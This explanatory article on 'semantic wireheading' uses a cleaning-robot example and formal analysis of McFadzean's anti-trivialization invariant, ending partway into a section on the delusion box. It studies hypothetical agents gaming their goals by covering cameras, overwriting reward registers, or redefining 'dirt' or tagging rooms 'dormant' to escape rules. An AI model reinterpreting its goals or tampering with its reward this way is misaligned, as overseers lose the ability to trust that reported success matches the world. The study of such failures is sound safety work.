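# Semantic wireheading: satisfying a goal by changing what its terms mean

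## What semantic wireheading is and how it differs from reward hacking

Semantic wireheading is a failure in which an agent counts its goal as met because the meaning of the goal's terms has changed, even though the world has not changed as the goal required. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, including a program, robot, person or institution. The term comes from AI safety, the study of how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Its earliest known use was in December 2025, in a self-published series of papers by David McFadzean that lists the AI system ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author.

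The term "semantic wireheading" builds on an older word, "wireheading". *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) traces that word to a 1969 story by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven about electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Experiments on animals in the 1950s had inspired the story. In AI, reward is the number a learning system receives as feedback on how well it is doing. AI researchers borrowed "wireheading" for systems that act on the measurement or the source of their reward instead of on what it was meant to measure. Reward hacking is the broader term for getting a high measured reward without doing what the designer intended.

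### A cleaning robot and five ways to a high score

Consider a household robot whose goal is "no dirt on the floor". It uses a camera to build a world model, an internal account of the room and how the room responds to the robot's actions. The objects, properties and distinctions in this model, such as floor, rug, crumb, dust and mud, make up the robot's ontology. "Dirt" is a predicate, a term that is true or false of a thing, and it appears in the goal but not in the ontology. The interpretation maps the goal's terms to features of the world model, and at the start it classifies crumbs, dust and mud as "dirt". Every minute, the robot counts the things in its current camera image that fall under "dirt" and writes a score into a memory cell called the reward register. The fewer it counts, the higher the score.

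A robot built to raise that score can do so in five ways.

| What the robot does | World | Observation | Reward | Meaning of "dirt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | Dirt leaves the room | Still accurate | Rises with the cleaning | Same |
| Sweeps the dirt under the rug | Dirt moves but stays in the room | Accurate, but misses the dirt | Rises because no dirt is in view | Same |
| Covers its camera | Floor stays dirty | Blocked | Rises because no dirt is in view | Same |
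| Overwrites its reward register | Floor stays dirty | Still accurate | Changes directly | Same |
| Decides that dust is not "dirt" | Floor stays dusty | Still accurate | Rises because dust no longer counts | Changes |

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes two stock examples of wireheading: a cleaning robot that closes its eyes, taken from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues, and one that finds the memory address of its reward and edits it. The paper also discusses a fix, which it credits to Hibbard, of scoring the robot on its world model instead of its raw observations. A robot that remembers the dirt then gains nothing by hiding it under a rug or covering the camera.

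The repair leaves other loopholes. Majha and colleagues point out that the robot could edit its stored beliefs, or rewrite the subroutine that updates them, so that it always believes whatever earns the most reward. It could also change what it means by "dirt" so that dust no longer counts. A robot with edited beliefs wrongly expects a clean floor, so its wheels will pick up dust it did not predict. But a robot that has changed the meaning of "dirt" still sees the dust and correctly expects it on its wheels, so a check on its predictions would find no error. Majha and colleagues' taxonomy does not cover this second robot, because they put mistakes that come from an agent's "different subjective definitions" beyond its scope.

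Suppose the robot's world model records only whether crumbs, dust and mud are present, so that it distinguishes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. The satisfaction region is the set of modeled situations that the robot counts as meeting its goal. While "dirt" includes all three substances, the region has one member, the bare floor. If "dirt" no longer includes dust, the region has a second member, the floor with only dust on it. A robot in a room with only dust on the floor then counts its goal as met, although it has removed no dust. If "dirt" no longer includes crumbs or mud either, all eight situations are in the region, and the robot counts its goal as met whatever is on the floor.

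### The definition and its three routes

McFadzean defines semantic wireheading in two slightly different ways. *Key Concepts*, a glossary of his framework, defines it as an agent reinterpreting its goals so that they become "trivially satisfiable", although nothing in the world has changed to match. *Anti-Trivialization Invariant (ATI)* (McFadzean, 2025) defines it as satisfying constraints through a drift in meaning rather than through changes in the modeled world. The dust robot's goal has become easier but not trivial, since six of the eight situations still fail, so the robot meets the second definition but not a strict reading of the first. The second definition also fits the anti-trivialization invariant, a proposed condition that a change of meaning alone may never enlarge the satisfaction region, even slightly. This broader definition is more useful, because an agent that relaxes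 its goal a tenth at a time eventually makes it as trivial as one that does so in a single step.

*Interpretation Preservation* (McFadzean, 2025) describes three ways a goal's meaning can shift: redefining predicates, shifting reference frames and altering self-descriptions. The robot redefined the predicate "dust". The word stayed in the goal, but the set of things it referred to changed.

Shifting a reference frame changes what the agent compares things with but keeps the predicate the same. "Clean" usually means clean by some standard. A robot that judged a kitchen floor dirty compared with a kitchen ready for guests can judge the same floor clean by comparing it with the garage instead. It can also reach that result by counting only the dirt that has arrived since breakfast, rather than all the dirt in the room.

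An agent that alters its self-description changes its self-model, which is its representation of what it is and where it ends. Suppose a robot must not bring dirt into the house, and it comes in from the garden with mud on its wheels. If it redescribes the wheels as equipment it is standing on rather than as part of itself, then by its new description the wheels brought in the mud and it hasn't broken the rule.

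The routes change different parts of the agent. *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* (McFadzean, 2025) represents an agent at time t as a triple (Oₜ, Mₜ, Sₜ) of ontology, semantic layer and self-model, all of which can change. Redefining a predicate changes M, and altering the self-description changes S. Shifting the frame could change either M or O, depending on whether the standard of comparison belongs to the word or to the way the agent divides the world into categories.

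McFadzean counts a loosening of the goal as a failure only when it comes "without corresponding representational enrichment", meaning without the agent's model becoming richer and predicting better. He needs some such condition, or no agent could learn anything about the subject of its goals. But it is the weakest part of the definition. Suppose the robot learns to tell mineral dust from flakes of skin, which improves its predictions about where dust gathers, and then exempts skin flakes from "dirt". Its model is richer and its goal is easier, but the richer model does not justify the exemption.

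*Kernel Formal Properties* (McFadzean, 2025) has a similar gap. Semantic wireheading is the first of its six "red-team" tests, which are meant to provoke a failure. The tester offers the agent two interpretations of its goal, one of which satisfies the goal trivially but makes the agent's model predict less accurately. The agent passes if it rejects that one. This test would not cover the original dust robot, because its new meaning doesn't reduce its predictive accuracy. The anti-trivialization invariant is stricter and would stop both the dust robot and the one that exempts skin flakes.

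*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates the form of a goal from its meaning, which is roughly the behaviour that counts as best under that goal. In one of its examples, a person who wants to eat out less adopts the goal of cooking at home more, which changes the words but barely changes the meaning. In semantic wireheading, the meaning changes while the words stay the same, so an owner who opens the robot's settings still finds "no dirt on the floor", exactly as she typed it.

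### Direction of fit

People often change what they mean by a word, and an agent that does so has not obviously done anything wrong. An example in G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps explain why it can be a failure. A man shops from a list his wife has given him, while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, and he corrects it by changing what he wrote. If the shopper buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine".

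John Searle later made "direction of fit" the standard name for this difference. A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, which means that it should change when it doesn't match the world. A desire, intention or goal has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so a mismatch is a reason to change the world. Wishful thinking gets the direction wrong for beliefs, since the thinker lets what he wants determine what he believes. Semantic wireheading gets it wrong for goals, since the agent removes the mismatch by changing what the goal's terms mean, as when a shopper with butter on his list decides that margarine is a kind of butter.

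The slip is easy because the same interpretation serves both beliefs and goals. The robot's concept of dust is part of its world model and should change as the robot learns more about dust. But that concept also helps determine what the goal requires. So when the robot revises it to improve its beliefs, the goal can change too, without anyone having chosen to change it.

A drop in the dirt count can also be legitimate. If the robot scrubs a dark patch for a week and then learns that it is a knot in the wood, it should stop counting the patch as dirt. Its count then falls even though the floor hasn't changed. The robot has kept the same idea of dirt and corrected a false belief about the patch, which is ordinary correction in the mind-to-world direction. The difficult cases lie somewhere between the knot and the dust, where learning changes both what the agent believes and what its words can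 sensibly mean.

### Armstrong's narrow channel

Several researchers tried to define wireheading before 2025, and their definitions differ in how far they allow for a change in what a goal's terms mean. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *Defining AI wireheading*, which Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) introduced to general readers, starts from a weather-controlling AI whose task is to increase air pressure. Armstrong counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, or builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them. If the AI instead fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible and not what its designers wanted, but Armstrong does not think it is wireheading.

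Armstrong's definition explains the difference by size. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel that was meant to measure that goal but no longer does. The barometers are tiny compared with the atmosphere, while carbon dioxide on a planetary scale is as large as the goal itself. Armstrong accepts that the line is blurred, since if the domes grew and merged until a single dome covered the Earth, the AI would simply have raised the air pressure.

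The camera and the register are clearly narrow channels, and the robot's concept of dirt may be one too. Armstrong deliberately does not specify the channel in advance; he asks whether some feature of the set-up can usefully play that part. A mapping from "dirt" to three substances is small compared with a floor, is meant to help measure cleanliness, and measures it badly after the change. So when the agent's goal is meant to capture a designer's goal, a deliberate reinterpretation can count as wireheading in Armstrong's sense. The definition fits less well when the meaning changes as a by-product of learning, without any manipulation.

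In the carbon dioxide case, the AI meets the goal without reinterpreting it, because the designers failed to narrow the sense its words had from the start. Similarly, a robot whose makers forgot to list dust under "dirt" has a badly specified goal, but it does not commit semantic wireheading when it drives past the dust. Semantic wireheading requires the goal's meaning to change so that it admits a situation it once excluded.

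### Everitt's gaming and tampering

In a comment under Armstrong's post, Tom Everitt, who works on the theory of reward in learning agents, said he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He uses "reward hacking" for cases where the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance, and he divides these into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward without changing that process, while in reward tampering it modifies the process. It may tamper with its reward function, its observations or the preferences of a user who gives it feedback. Everitt's term for what Armstrong describes is "tampering with goal measurement". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Everitt co-wrote, also notes that people sometimes use "wireheading" for tampering with the program that implements the reward function,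 or with its output.

Later authors use "wireheading" similarly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats it as a subset of reward hacking in which agents manipulate the measurement process rather than working on the task.

On this scheme, the robot that sweeps dirt under the rug is gaming its reward, and the robots that cover the camera or overwrite the register are tampering. The dust robot could fit either category, depending on where the meaning of "dirt" is stored. In the set-up above, the robot's score depends on its own concept of dirt, so changing that concept changes the process that computes the reward, which is an unusual kind of reward tampering.

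If the scoring is moved to a separate box on the wall, with its own camera and a fixed list of what counts as dirt, the robot can still decide that dust is not dirt, stop sweeping it up and consider its job done. But now its reward falls. More training might well correct the robot, but until then it judges its goal satisfied without having hacked any reward. Reward hacking can also occur without semantic wireheading, because a robot that overwrites its reward register may still know that the floor is filthy. Reward hacking concerns the gap between a measured reward and the designer's intention, while semantic wireheading concerns the agent's own judgement that it has succeeded. Semantic wireheading can therefore occur in agents that have no reward signal, such as a program that plans towards a stated goal, or a committee.

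### Drift and hacking in Herd and colleagues

The closest earlier idea comes from Herd and colleagues, who sort changes in an agent's effective goals into four types. Motivation drift is a change in the agent's actual preferences, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift is a change in how the agent interprets the world as it learns. In their example, a person decides that "pets" should include cows, so cows deserve the same protection. The other two types are deliberate, and Herd and colleagues class both as wireheading. In motivation hacking, an agent edits its own motivation system. In representation hacking, it changes the representations in its world model so that they trigger more predictions of value.

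This comes very close to McFadzean's idea and predates it by seven years. Herd and colleagues warn in their introduction that an agent may alter its representations so that "its goals seem to be fulfilled when they are actually not". But in their main example, an agent that values cute, fluffy bunnies builds a virtual environment whose sense-data indicate that the bunnies are well, because that takes less trouble than maintaining a habitat for real ones. This is a more elaborate way of covering the camera, because it changes what the agent observes. The word "bunny" may still mean a live animal to the agent.

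The example can also be read as semantic wireheading. If the agent knows that its bunnies are simulated and counts them anyway, it has widened the meaning of "bunny". Herd and colleagues seem to have this possibility in mind when they recommend defining goals so carefully that simulations cannot fulfil them. Their other example, Buddhism and similar belief systems, fits more directly. On their account, these systems advocate deliberately reinterpreting the meaning and value of events in the physical world. They add that this probably crosses into motivation hacking too. The reinterpretation is the part that matches semantic wireheading, whether or not the account describes Buddhism accurately.

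The two schemes also use different criteria. Herd and colleagues separate drift from hacking by whether the agent intended the change, while McFadzean's conditions concern whether the goal became easier, regardless of intention. Semantic wireheading therefore includes only some representation hacking and only some representation drift. For example, someone who starts to count cows as pets has changed the meaning of a term, but now has more animals to look after. The satisfaction region has shrunk, so this is drift without wireheading.

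Herd and colleagues also argue that the standard reply to wireheading does not deal with representation hacking. That reply is to have the agent judge every plan by its present goals, applied to the future that its model predicts. If the robot considers overwriting its register, it predicts a dirty floor with a high number beside it, rates that future poorly by its present goal, and rejects the plan. Herd and colleagues accept that this works in the abstract against motivation hacking, though they have doubts about how much computing power it needs. The example of the dust robot suggests why it fails against representation hacking. If someone offered the robot the new meaning of "dirt" as a plan, it could judge the plan by the old meaning and refuse. But concepts mostly change during learning, without the agent considering the change as an option, and afterward the "present goal" it uses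 to judge plans is already the looser one.

Herd and colleagues end with a dilemma. Hard-wired goals remove motivation drift and reduce the risk of hacking, but they leave the agent exposed to representation drift, because a fixed formula can come to refer to something else as the agent's concepts change. A motivation system modelled on the human one lets value spread to associated ideas. For instance, people who lose their religious faith often go on helping the poor. This makes an agent's values more stable when its concepts change, but also more vulnerable to both kinds of hacking. The argument rests on reasoning about designs, with no experiment to support it.

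### Where the term comes from

Much less has been written about "semantic wireheading" than about the older terms. Its earliest dated use is in *Kernel Formal Properties* (16 December 2025), where the red-team test is called "Goal Laundering (Semantic Wireheading)". *The Axionic Kernel* (2025), a blog post from the same day, describes the pattern without using the term: people specify a goal, the agent improves its world model, and the goal then acquires an interpretation that makes success easier. The post claims that most failures of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) reduce to this pattern, and supports the claim with a list of failure types but no experiment. Five days later, *Axionic Agency Lab* (2025) announced a research group of that name, which studies the conditions under which a system counts as an agent.

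The wordings attributed to McFadzean above come from study notes on his papers, not from the papers themselves. The front page of the site hosting the notes, *Axionic Agency Research*, presents them as the understanding of "an AI studying the framework". The site's index, *Axionic Papers*, describes them as working notes, refers readers to the Lab for the authoritative text, and says the first pass took about three days. An AI system shares the credit for the papers, and an AI system wrote the summaries, so readers should be careful about relying on the exact wording of a definition.

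A few web searches, one search of preprints and one of news turned up the phrase only on that site. They turned up no peer review of the series and no discussion of it by outsiders. A search this small could have missed something, but it suggests that nobody outside the project has tested McFadzean's definitions. If so, evidence that agents fail in this way has to come from research that uses other names for the failure.

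## A rule weakened by an added condition

The smallest example of semantic wireheading in McFadzean's papers has one rule and eight situations, so a reader can check it by hand. It comes from *Adversarial Refinement Attacks* (McFadzean, 2025), where he tries to break his own proposals with changes of meaning that look legitimate but free the agent from its rules. He calls this one "shadow predicate inflation".

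### How the rule loosens

The rule has the form "if P, then Q". For the cleaning robot, let P be "the room is dusty" and Q be "the robot sweeps the room". Each predicate can be true or false, which gives four situations. The rule fails only when the room is dusty and the robot does not sweep it. A room without dust satisfies the rule whether or not the robot sweeps it, because the rule requires sweeping only when the room is dusty. The satisfaction region therefore contains three of the four situations.

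The next change of ontology is a refinement, which adds a distinction and keeps the old ones. The robot starts to sort rooms into "active" and "dormant". McFadzean calls the new predicate Z and stipulates that it has no predictive consequences. Dormant rooms look the same to the camera as active ones and gather dust just as fast. The number of situations doubles to eight. If the robot leaves its rule unchanged, the rule fails in two of them, the active and dormant versions of the dusty, unswept room. The other six meet the rule, the same three-quarters as before.

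The robot then changes what P means by defining a new predicate P′ as "P and Z" and applying the old rule to P′. The rule becomes "if a room is dusty and active, sweep it", which seven of the eight situations satisfy.

| Dusty (P) | Swept (Q) | Active (Z) | "If dusty, sweep" | "If dusty and active, sweep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Met | Met |
| Yes | Yes | No | Met | Met |
| Yes | No | Yes | Broken | Broken |
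| Yes | No | No | Broken | Met |
| No | Yes | Yes | Met | Met |
| No | Yes | No | Met | Met |
| No | No | Yes | Met | Met |
| No | No | No | Met | Met |

The two rules differ only in the fourth row, the dusty, dormant room that nobody sweeps. Yesterday the robot had to sweep that room. Today it doesn't, only because it tagged the room dormant. If it can assign tags as it likes, it can mark every room dormant and never sweep again. It would then satisfy its rule vacuously, because the rule's condition would never apply. In logic, "if P and Z, then Q" is equivalent to "if P, then either Q or not Z". So the robot can comply by either sweeping a dusty room or tagging it dormant, and tagging is less work.

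If the robot stores the change in its definition of "dusty", the wording of the rule stays the same, as it did with "dirt". The pigs in George Orwell's *Animal Farm* (1945) instead change the wording, adding "with sheets" to the commandment against sleeping in a bed and "without cause" to the one against killing other animals. *Structural Alignment* (2025), a blog post on McFadzean's framework, gives an example closer to AI, in which an agent has the goal of reducing suffering. The agent comes to count only "high-measure" suffering, meaning suffering in the outcomes it gives the most weight.

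An agent can also add conditions repeatedly. Suppose the robot invents ten tags and sweeps a dusty room only if all ten are true. It now distinguishes 4,096 situations, and its rule is violated in only one of them. Each tag exempts only half of the remaining cases, so no single step looks drastic.

### Five conditions for a preserved interpretation

McFadzean needs a way to tell when a goal's meaning has survived a change like this, without forbidding the agent to learn. *Interpretation Preservation* sets five conditions, all about whether the agent's rules still constrain it.

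Non-vacuity requires that each distinction the agent used to judge situations have a successor that some modeled situations satisfy and others violate. McFadzean writes this as Entropy(d′) > 0, where d′ is the successor. Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is, and it is zero when the answer is always the same. If all situations are equally likely, the original rule has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, the rule with one tag has 0.54, and the rule with ten tags has 0.003. All three are above zero, so all three rules meet the condition. It would stop the robot only if every modeled situation satisfied the rule or every one violated it.

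The second condition, constraint transport, requires each old rule to have a counterpart that still binds the agent, depends on the other rules as the old one did, and is not "arbitrarily weakened". The robot's new rule is derived from the old one, but half of the cases that used to break the rule no longer count as violations. This weakening seems arbitrary, because it is based on a tag with no content.

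In McFadzean's account of semantic wireheading, anti-trivialization forbids making rules easier to satisfy without enriching the model. The robot violates this ban if it can satisfy the rule by retagging rooms.

Evaluator integrity requires whatever applies the rules to stay separate from what it judges. McFadzean allows an agent to evaluate itself, as long as the evaluation doesn't become automatic approval. A robot comes close to automatic approval when its own tagging decides whether the rule applies.

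The fifth condition, cross-model coherence, requires the agent's terms to apply to hypothetical and uncertain situations as well as past ones. If the robot tagged a room as dormant only after failing to sweep it, the rule would merely describe whatever the robot had done. A robot that assigns its tags in advance meets this condition.

On a plain reading, the shadow predicate fails at least constraint transport, and it also fails anti-trivialization if the robot controls the tags. This is a problem for *Failure Theorems* (McFadzean, 2025), which uses the same example to prove that the five conditions are not enough. The proof requires the shadow predicate to meet all five conditions, pass the refinement symmetry invariant (a separate condition on swapping roles within the rules), and fail only the anti-trivialization invariant.

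*Anti-Trivialization Invariant (ATI)* offers a partial solution. It describes the earlier anti-trivialization condition as banning complete vacuity, where every situation satisfies the rules, and the invariant as a stronger version that also bans small steps. On that reading, a robot that assigned its tags by tossing a coin would meet the earlier condition, because it could not count on escaping the rule. A robot that chooses its own tags would still fail, because it can satisfy everything by reinterpretation. The words "arbitrarily weakened" in constraint transport cannot be read that narrowly. The theorem may hold under looser conditions, but it does not follow from the conditions as stated.

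The robot's refinement might not qualify for these tests. In *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport*, McFadzean admits only refinements that increase an agent's "expressive or predictive capacity". Z predicts nothing, but it meets this condition because it lets the robot express a new distinction. McFadzean also excludes basic terms whose meaning the agent asserts instead of constructing from other things. Z, a tag with no observable difference behind it, looks very much like such a term. If it is one, the refinement is inadmissible from the start, and the invariant never applies to its own leading example.

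### The invariant's formula

The anti-trivialization invariant, or ATI, replaces the vague word "easier" with a comparison of two satisfaction regions, S_old before a change of meaning and S_new after it. The new region must fit inside what the refinement makes of the old one:

S_new ⊆ R(S_old)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". R is the refinement map, which *Formalizing RSI via Semantic Gauge Structure* (McFadzean, 2025) defines as a function from the old situations to the new ones, without assuming that it has an inverse. The rule requires every situation that counts as success after the change to come from one that counted as success before it. An agent may discover that its goal is harder to meet than it thought, but it may not make the goal easier by reinterpreting it.

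The idea is clear, but the formula fails on McFadzean's own example. A function gives one output for each input, so R must map the old "dusty, unswept" room to either its active version or its dormant version, not both. If R always maps to the active version, R(S_old) contains three situations, all with active rooms. The rewritten rule is satisfied in seven situations, so the formula correctly rejects it. But the unchanged rule is satisfied in six, so the formula rejects it too. No other choice of R helps, because three old situations can have at most three images.

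A clean, dormant room has no ancestor under this R, so the robot would have to count it as a failure. McFadzean partly intends this. *Anti-Trivialization Invariant (ATI)* treats situations with no counterpart in the old ontology as unsatisfied by default, so that an agent cannot escape its rules by inventing new situations. This caution is sensible for situations the agent has never considered, but a clean, dormant room is an old situation with one more detail. A robot that followed the formula strictly could keep at most three satisfying situations out of eight, and after ten idle distinctions, at most three out of 4,096. Its goal would become almost impossible to meet even though it had learned nothing about dust.

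McFadzean also gives a second version, which he describes as equivalent:

R⁻¹(S_new) ⊆ S_old

R⁻¹(S_new) is the set of old situations that R maps into the new satisfaction region. If R maps old situations to active rooms, this set contains the same three situations that satisfied the old rule, whether the rule is unchanged or rewritten, so the formula accepts both versions. It misses the loophole, the dusty, dormant, unswept room, because no old situation maps to it under this R. If R maps old situations to dormant rooms, the old "dusty, unswept" room maps to the loophole and the formula rejects the rewritten rule. The result depends on an arbitrary choice of R, and an agent that wanted the weaker rule would choose active rooms.

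The two versions agree in general only when R pairs the old and new situations one to one with none left over, which is impossible with four old situations and eight new ones. *Refinement Symmetry Invariant (RSI)* (McFadzean, 2025) contains a related clause, under which an old situation satisfies the old rules if and only if its image satisfies the new ones. This clause depends on the choice of R in the same way.

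| Test | R picks | Unchanged rule | Rule with the added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_new ⊆ R(S_old) | Active rooms | Rejects | Rejects |
| S_new ⊆ R(S_old) | Dormant rooms | Rejects | Rejects |
| R⁻¹(S_new) ⊆ S_old | Active rooms | Accepts | Accepts |
| R⁻¹(S_new) ⊆ S_old | Dormant rooms | Accepts | Rejects |
| The "if and only if" clause | Active rooms | Accepts | Accepts |
| The "if and only if" clause | Dormant rooms | Accepts | Rejects |
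| F(S_new) ⊆ S_old | (F replaces R) | Accepts | Rejects |

The last row fixes the problem by reversing F, so that it maps each new situation to the old one you get by ignoring which rooms are active. Each new situation has exactly one such old situation, so the mapping requires no choice. The six situations that satisfy the unchanged rule map to the three that satisfied it originally, so the test accepts them. The loophole maps to "dusty, unswept", which broke the old rule, so the test rejects the rewritten rule.

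The result is the same if R sends each old situation to all of its more detailed versions. McFadzean's two formulas are then equivalent, as he describes them. His prose also fits this reading, since one of his stress tests requires any satisfying new situation to "map back" to a satisfying old one. So the mistake is probably in the notation, not the idea. It may not be McFadzean's, because the formulas come from the AI-written study notes rather than his papers. From here on, "the ATI" means the repaired version.

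*Adversarial Refinement Attacks* considers a different problem, in which an agent merges many old situations into a single new one that satisfies its rules. The robot might replace "swept" and "unswept" with the single category "attended to". McFadzean accepts that the ATI blocks this only if the definition of refinement already forbids such merging, and he relies on the requirement that old distinctions stay expressible. But *Formalizing RSI via Semantic Gauge Structure* lets a refinement prune detail, and *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* lets an agent drop a concept if it can explain why its earlier inferences used the concept and why they fail now. Science needs to be able to drop concepts, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance they once thought escaped from burning things. Once refinements can discard detail and concepts, someone has to decide which mergers are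 legitimate, and the ATI does not help with that.

The ATI can also miss a weakened rule when the agent has more than one rule, because a situation is in the satisfaction region only if it breaks none of them. Suppose the robot must sweep dusty rooms and finish by noon, and it reinterprets the first rule as "if a room is dusty and it is not yet noon, sweep it". This exempts only situations in which the robot is late, and those already broke the second rule. The satisfaction region contains the same three of the eight possible situations before and after, so the ATI doesn't detect the change. But a robot that misses its deadline now has no reason to keep sweeping. A test that compared which rules each situation breaks, not just whether it breaks any, would catch this.

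### When the exemption is right

Even the repaired ATI rejects some ordinary learning. Suppose an agent has the rule "if a gas smells, leave the room". At first it can tell gases apart only by whether they smell. Then it learns some chemistry and finds that some smelly gases are toxic, while others, such as coffee vapour, are harmless. It changes its rule to "if a gas smells and is toxic, leave the room".

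This has the same form as the robot's excuse. If P is "the gas smells", Q is "the agent leaves" and Z is "the gas is toxic", the table of eight situations is the same. Three out of four situations satisfied the original rule, six out of eight satisfy it once the agent can recognize toxicity, and seven out of eight satisfy the new version. In the added situation, the gas smells but isn't toxic and the agent stays, as when it smells coffee. The ATI rules out this change, though most people would call it an improvement, because if the agent forgets about toxicity, the added situation is one where the gas smells and the agent stays, which broke the original rule.

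No other formula based on the same information would help. According to McFadzean, the ATI refers only to the situations the agent can model, the refinement map and the agent's own standard of satisfaction. The gas agent and the dust robot are identical in these respects apart from the labels, so any test that uses nothing else must treat them alike. The difference is that toxicity predicts who will fall ill while "dormant" predicts nothing, and a list of satisfying situations doesn't include what a term predicts.

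Learning more does not help the agent. Carbon monoxide is toxic and has no smell, so an agent that knew this would want the rule "if a gas is toxic, leave the room". That rule fails in two situations out of eight, the same number as the original rule, so by a simple count it is no easier to satisfy. The ATI still rejects it, because one of the six situations that satisfy it is the agent staying with its coffee. The ATI would accept "if a gas smells or is toxic, leave the room", which only five situations satisfy.

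An agent under the ATI can therefore add precautions but never drop one. This matters most when the agent makes a mistake. If it wrongly decides that the air near refrigerators is toxic and extends the rule to refrigerators, its satisfaction region shrinks, so the ATI allows the change. When the agent discovers the error, it can't go back to the old rule, because that would enlarge the region and the ATI compares each change only with the rule just before it.

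McFadzean's papers treat cases like this inconsistently. *Interpretation Preservation* would let the gas agent change its rule, because its anti-trivialization condition applies only when the agent's model has not become richer. The commentary on the ATI also allows a goal to become easier when the agent has discovered something "predictively useful", but the formula contains no such exception. *Structural Alignment I* (McFadzean, 2025), dated one day later, weakens the invariant itself. Satisfaction regions may now expand if there is a "corresponding structural change", and an agent may give up an obsolete feature of its goal if a successor restores both the goal's dependence on the world and the model's predictive adequacy. This version can accept the gas agent's change, but it loses the exactness that distinguished the ATI from the earlier condition.

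The strict formula still applies to the gas agent even if it covers only changes of meaning. A defender of the formula could object that the agent learned a fact, but learning is only the first of two steps. The agent first learns to recognize toxic gases while keeping its old rule, which leaves six satisfying situations out of eight. It then rewrites the rule without learning anything further, and the six become seven. This second step is purely a change of meaning, as the robot's is. The chemistry justifies the agent's step and the tags don't justify the robot's, but both are changes of meaning, whether justified or not. *Candidate Semantic Invariants* (McFadzean, 2025) lists as the main threat to the ATI a closely related worry, that there may be no way to formalize "semantic-only" change without assuming something about what the world really contains.

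A better defence of the ATI is that, although it forbids good exemptions, the agent should not be the one to grant them. An employee who thinks a safety rule is too broad may well be right, but he follows it while he asks his manager to change it. Similarly, an agent under the ATI would keep leaving rooms that smell of coffee until its owner edited the rule. That is a nuisance, but the same strictness stops the robot that tags its rooms dormant, and the owner doesn't have to judge the agent's reasons before it acts on them.

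McFadzean cannot use this defence, because *Candidate Semantic Invariants* lists "ask user", authority and oversight among the ingredients that always disqualify an invariant. He wants a condition that an agent can meet without appealing to anyone else. Without an owner who can loosen the rule, the agent must keep every precaution it has ever adopted. A designer willing to rely on an owner could avoid this problem by combining the ATI with the owner's permission.

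### Whether the new condition must predict something

If the agent must decide for itself, the obvious test is whether Z predicts anything. This test gives the right answer for both toxicity, which does, and "dormant", which does not. A preference for simple models would also remove the robot's tag, since the tag makes the model longer without improving its predictions. McFadzean relies on a similar idea in *Structural Alignment I*, where he argues that distortions which make a goal easier will damage the agent's predictions. The shadow predicate is a counterexample because it leaves every prediction as accurate as before, as did the dust robot's new meaning of "dirt".

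Requiring Z to improve predictions closes that gap, but only if the agent applies the test before it starts acting on Z. Suppose the robot starts using its tags on Monday, sweeping the active rooms and leaving the dormant ones. By Friday the dormant rooms are full of dust and the active ones are clean. The tag predicted nothing on Monday, but it now predicts where the dust is, so a robot that ran the test on Friday would keep it. Any distinction that an agent acts on will start to predict the effects of the agent's own actions.

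A distinction can predict a great deal and still be irrelevant to the rule. In the northern hemisphere, rooms that face north are colder and darker than rooms that face south, so a robot that learns which way a room faces can predict its temperature and light more accurately. Suppose it then adopts the rule "if a room is dusty and faces north, sweep it". The added condition, Z, passes the test, but the robot no longer has to sweep dusty rooms that face other ways. The robot that exempted skin flakes from "dirt" had the same kind of excuse, as did Orwell's pigs, since sheets are a real feature of a bed and a good predictor of how comfortable it will be.

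Toxicity is a good reason for an exemption because it predicts the harm that the rule was there to prevent. A stricter test could make this explicit. Let H be the harm and let Pr stand for probability. The agent may exempt a situation only if the harm is no more likely there than in situations that the rule already permits:

Pr(H | P, not Q, not Z) ≤ Pr(H | not P, not Q)

The vertical bar means "given". For the gas agent, the left side is the chance of poisoning if it stays with a gas that smells but is harmless, and the right side is the chance of poisoning if it stays when it smells nothing. The left side may well be lower, because odorless air could contain carbon monoxide. For the robot, H is dust left on the floor at the end of the day. An unswept dusty room still has its dust whether it is dormant or faces south, while most rooms without dust stay that way. The test therefore rejects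 both excuses.

This test separates all the examples so far, but it needs an H, and the rule does not supply one. "If a gas smells, leave the room" does not mention poisoning, and whoever wrote it might have been thinking of explosions. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is not poisonous in the way that carbon monoxide is, but it burns and can explode, so suppliers add a strong odorant to help people notice a leak. An agent that assumed the rule was meant to prevent poisoning would learn that methane is not toxic, exempt it, and stay in a kitchen with a leaking stove. The agent would be right about the chemistry and have a richer model than before, and it would also pass the stricter test, but only because it was using the wrong H.

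Writing the purpose into the goal doesn't prevent this either, because the agent can reinterpret the terms of the purpose too. An agent told to leave whenever a gas would cause harm can learn, correctly, that some gases act within minutes and others over years. It can then take "harm" to mean harm within the hour. The distinction between fast and slow poisons is real, predictive and relevant to safety, but the agent has used it to add a condition that lets it stay in the room with the slow ones.

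## Agents that can alter their own observations

A robot that tags rooms as dormant to avoid sweeping them must have some reason to want an easier rule. Theorists have long studied the simpler question of whether an agent would fake its own observations if it could. The answer depends on whether its goal is about the observations or about the world. An agent whose goal is about the world has a good reason to leave its senses and its goal alone, but that reason may not stop it from changing what the goal means.

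### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world. At each step, the box applies a function to the observation the world produces and passes the result to the agent. The agent writes this function as part of its action. At the start, the function leaves observations unchanged. The robot that covers its camera has a crude delusion box, while a full one would let it see whatever floor it chose.

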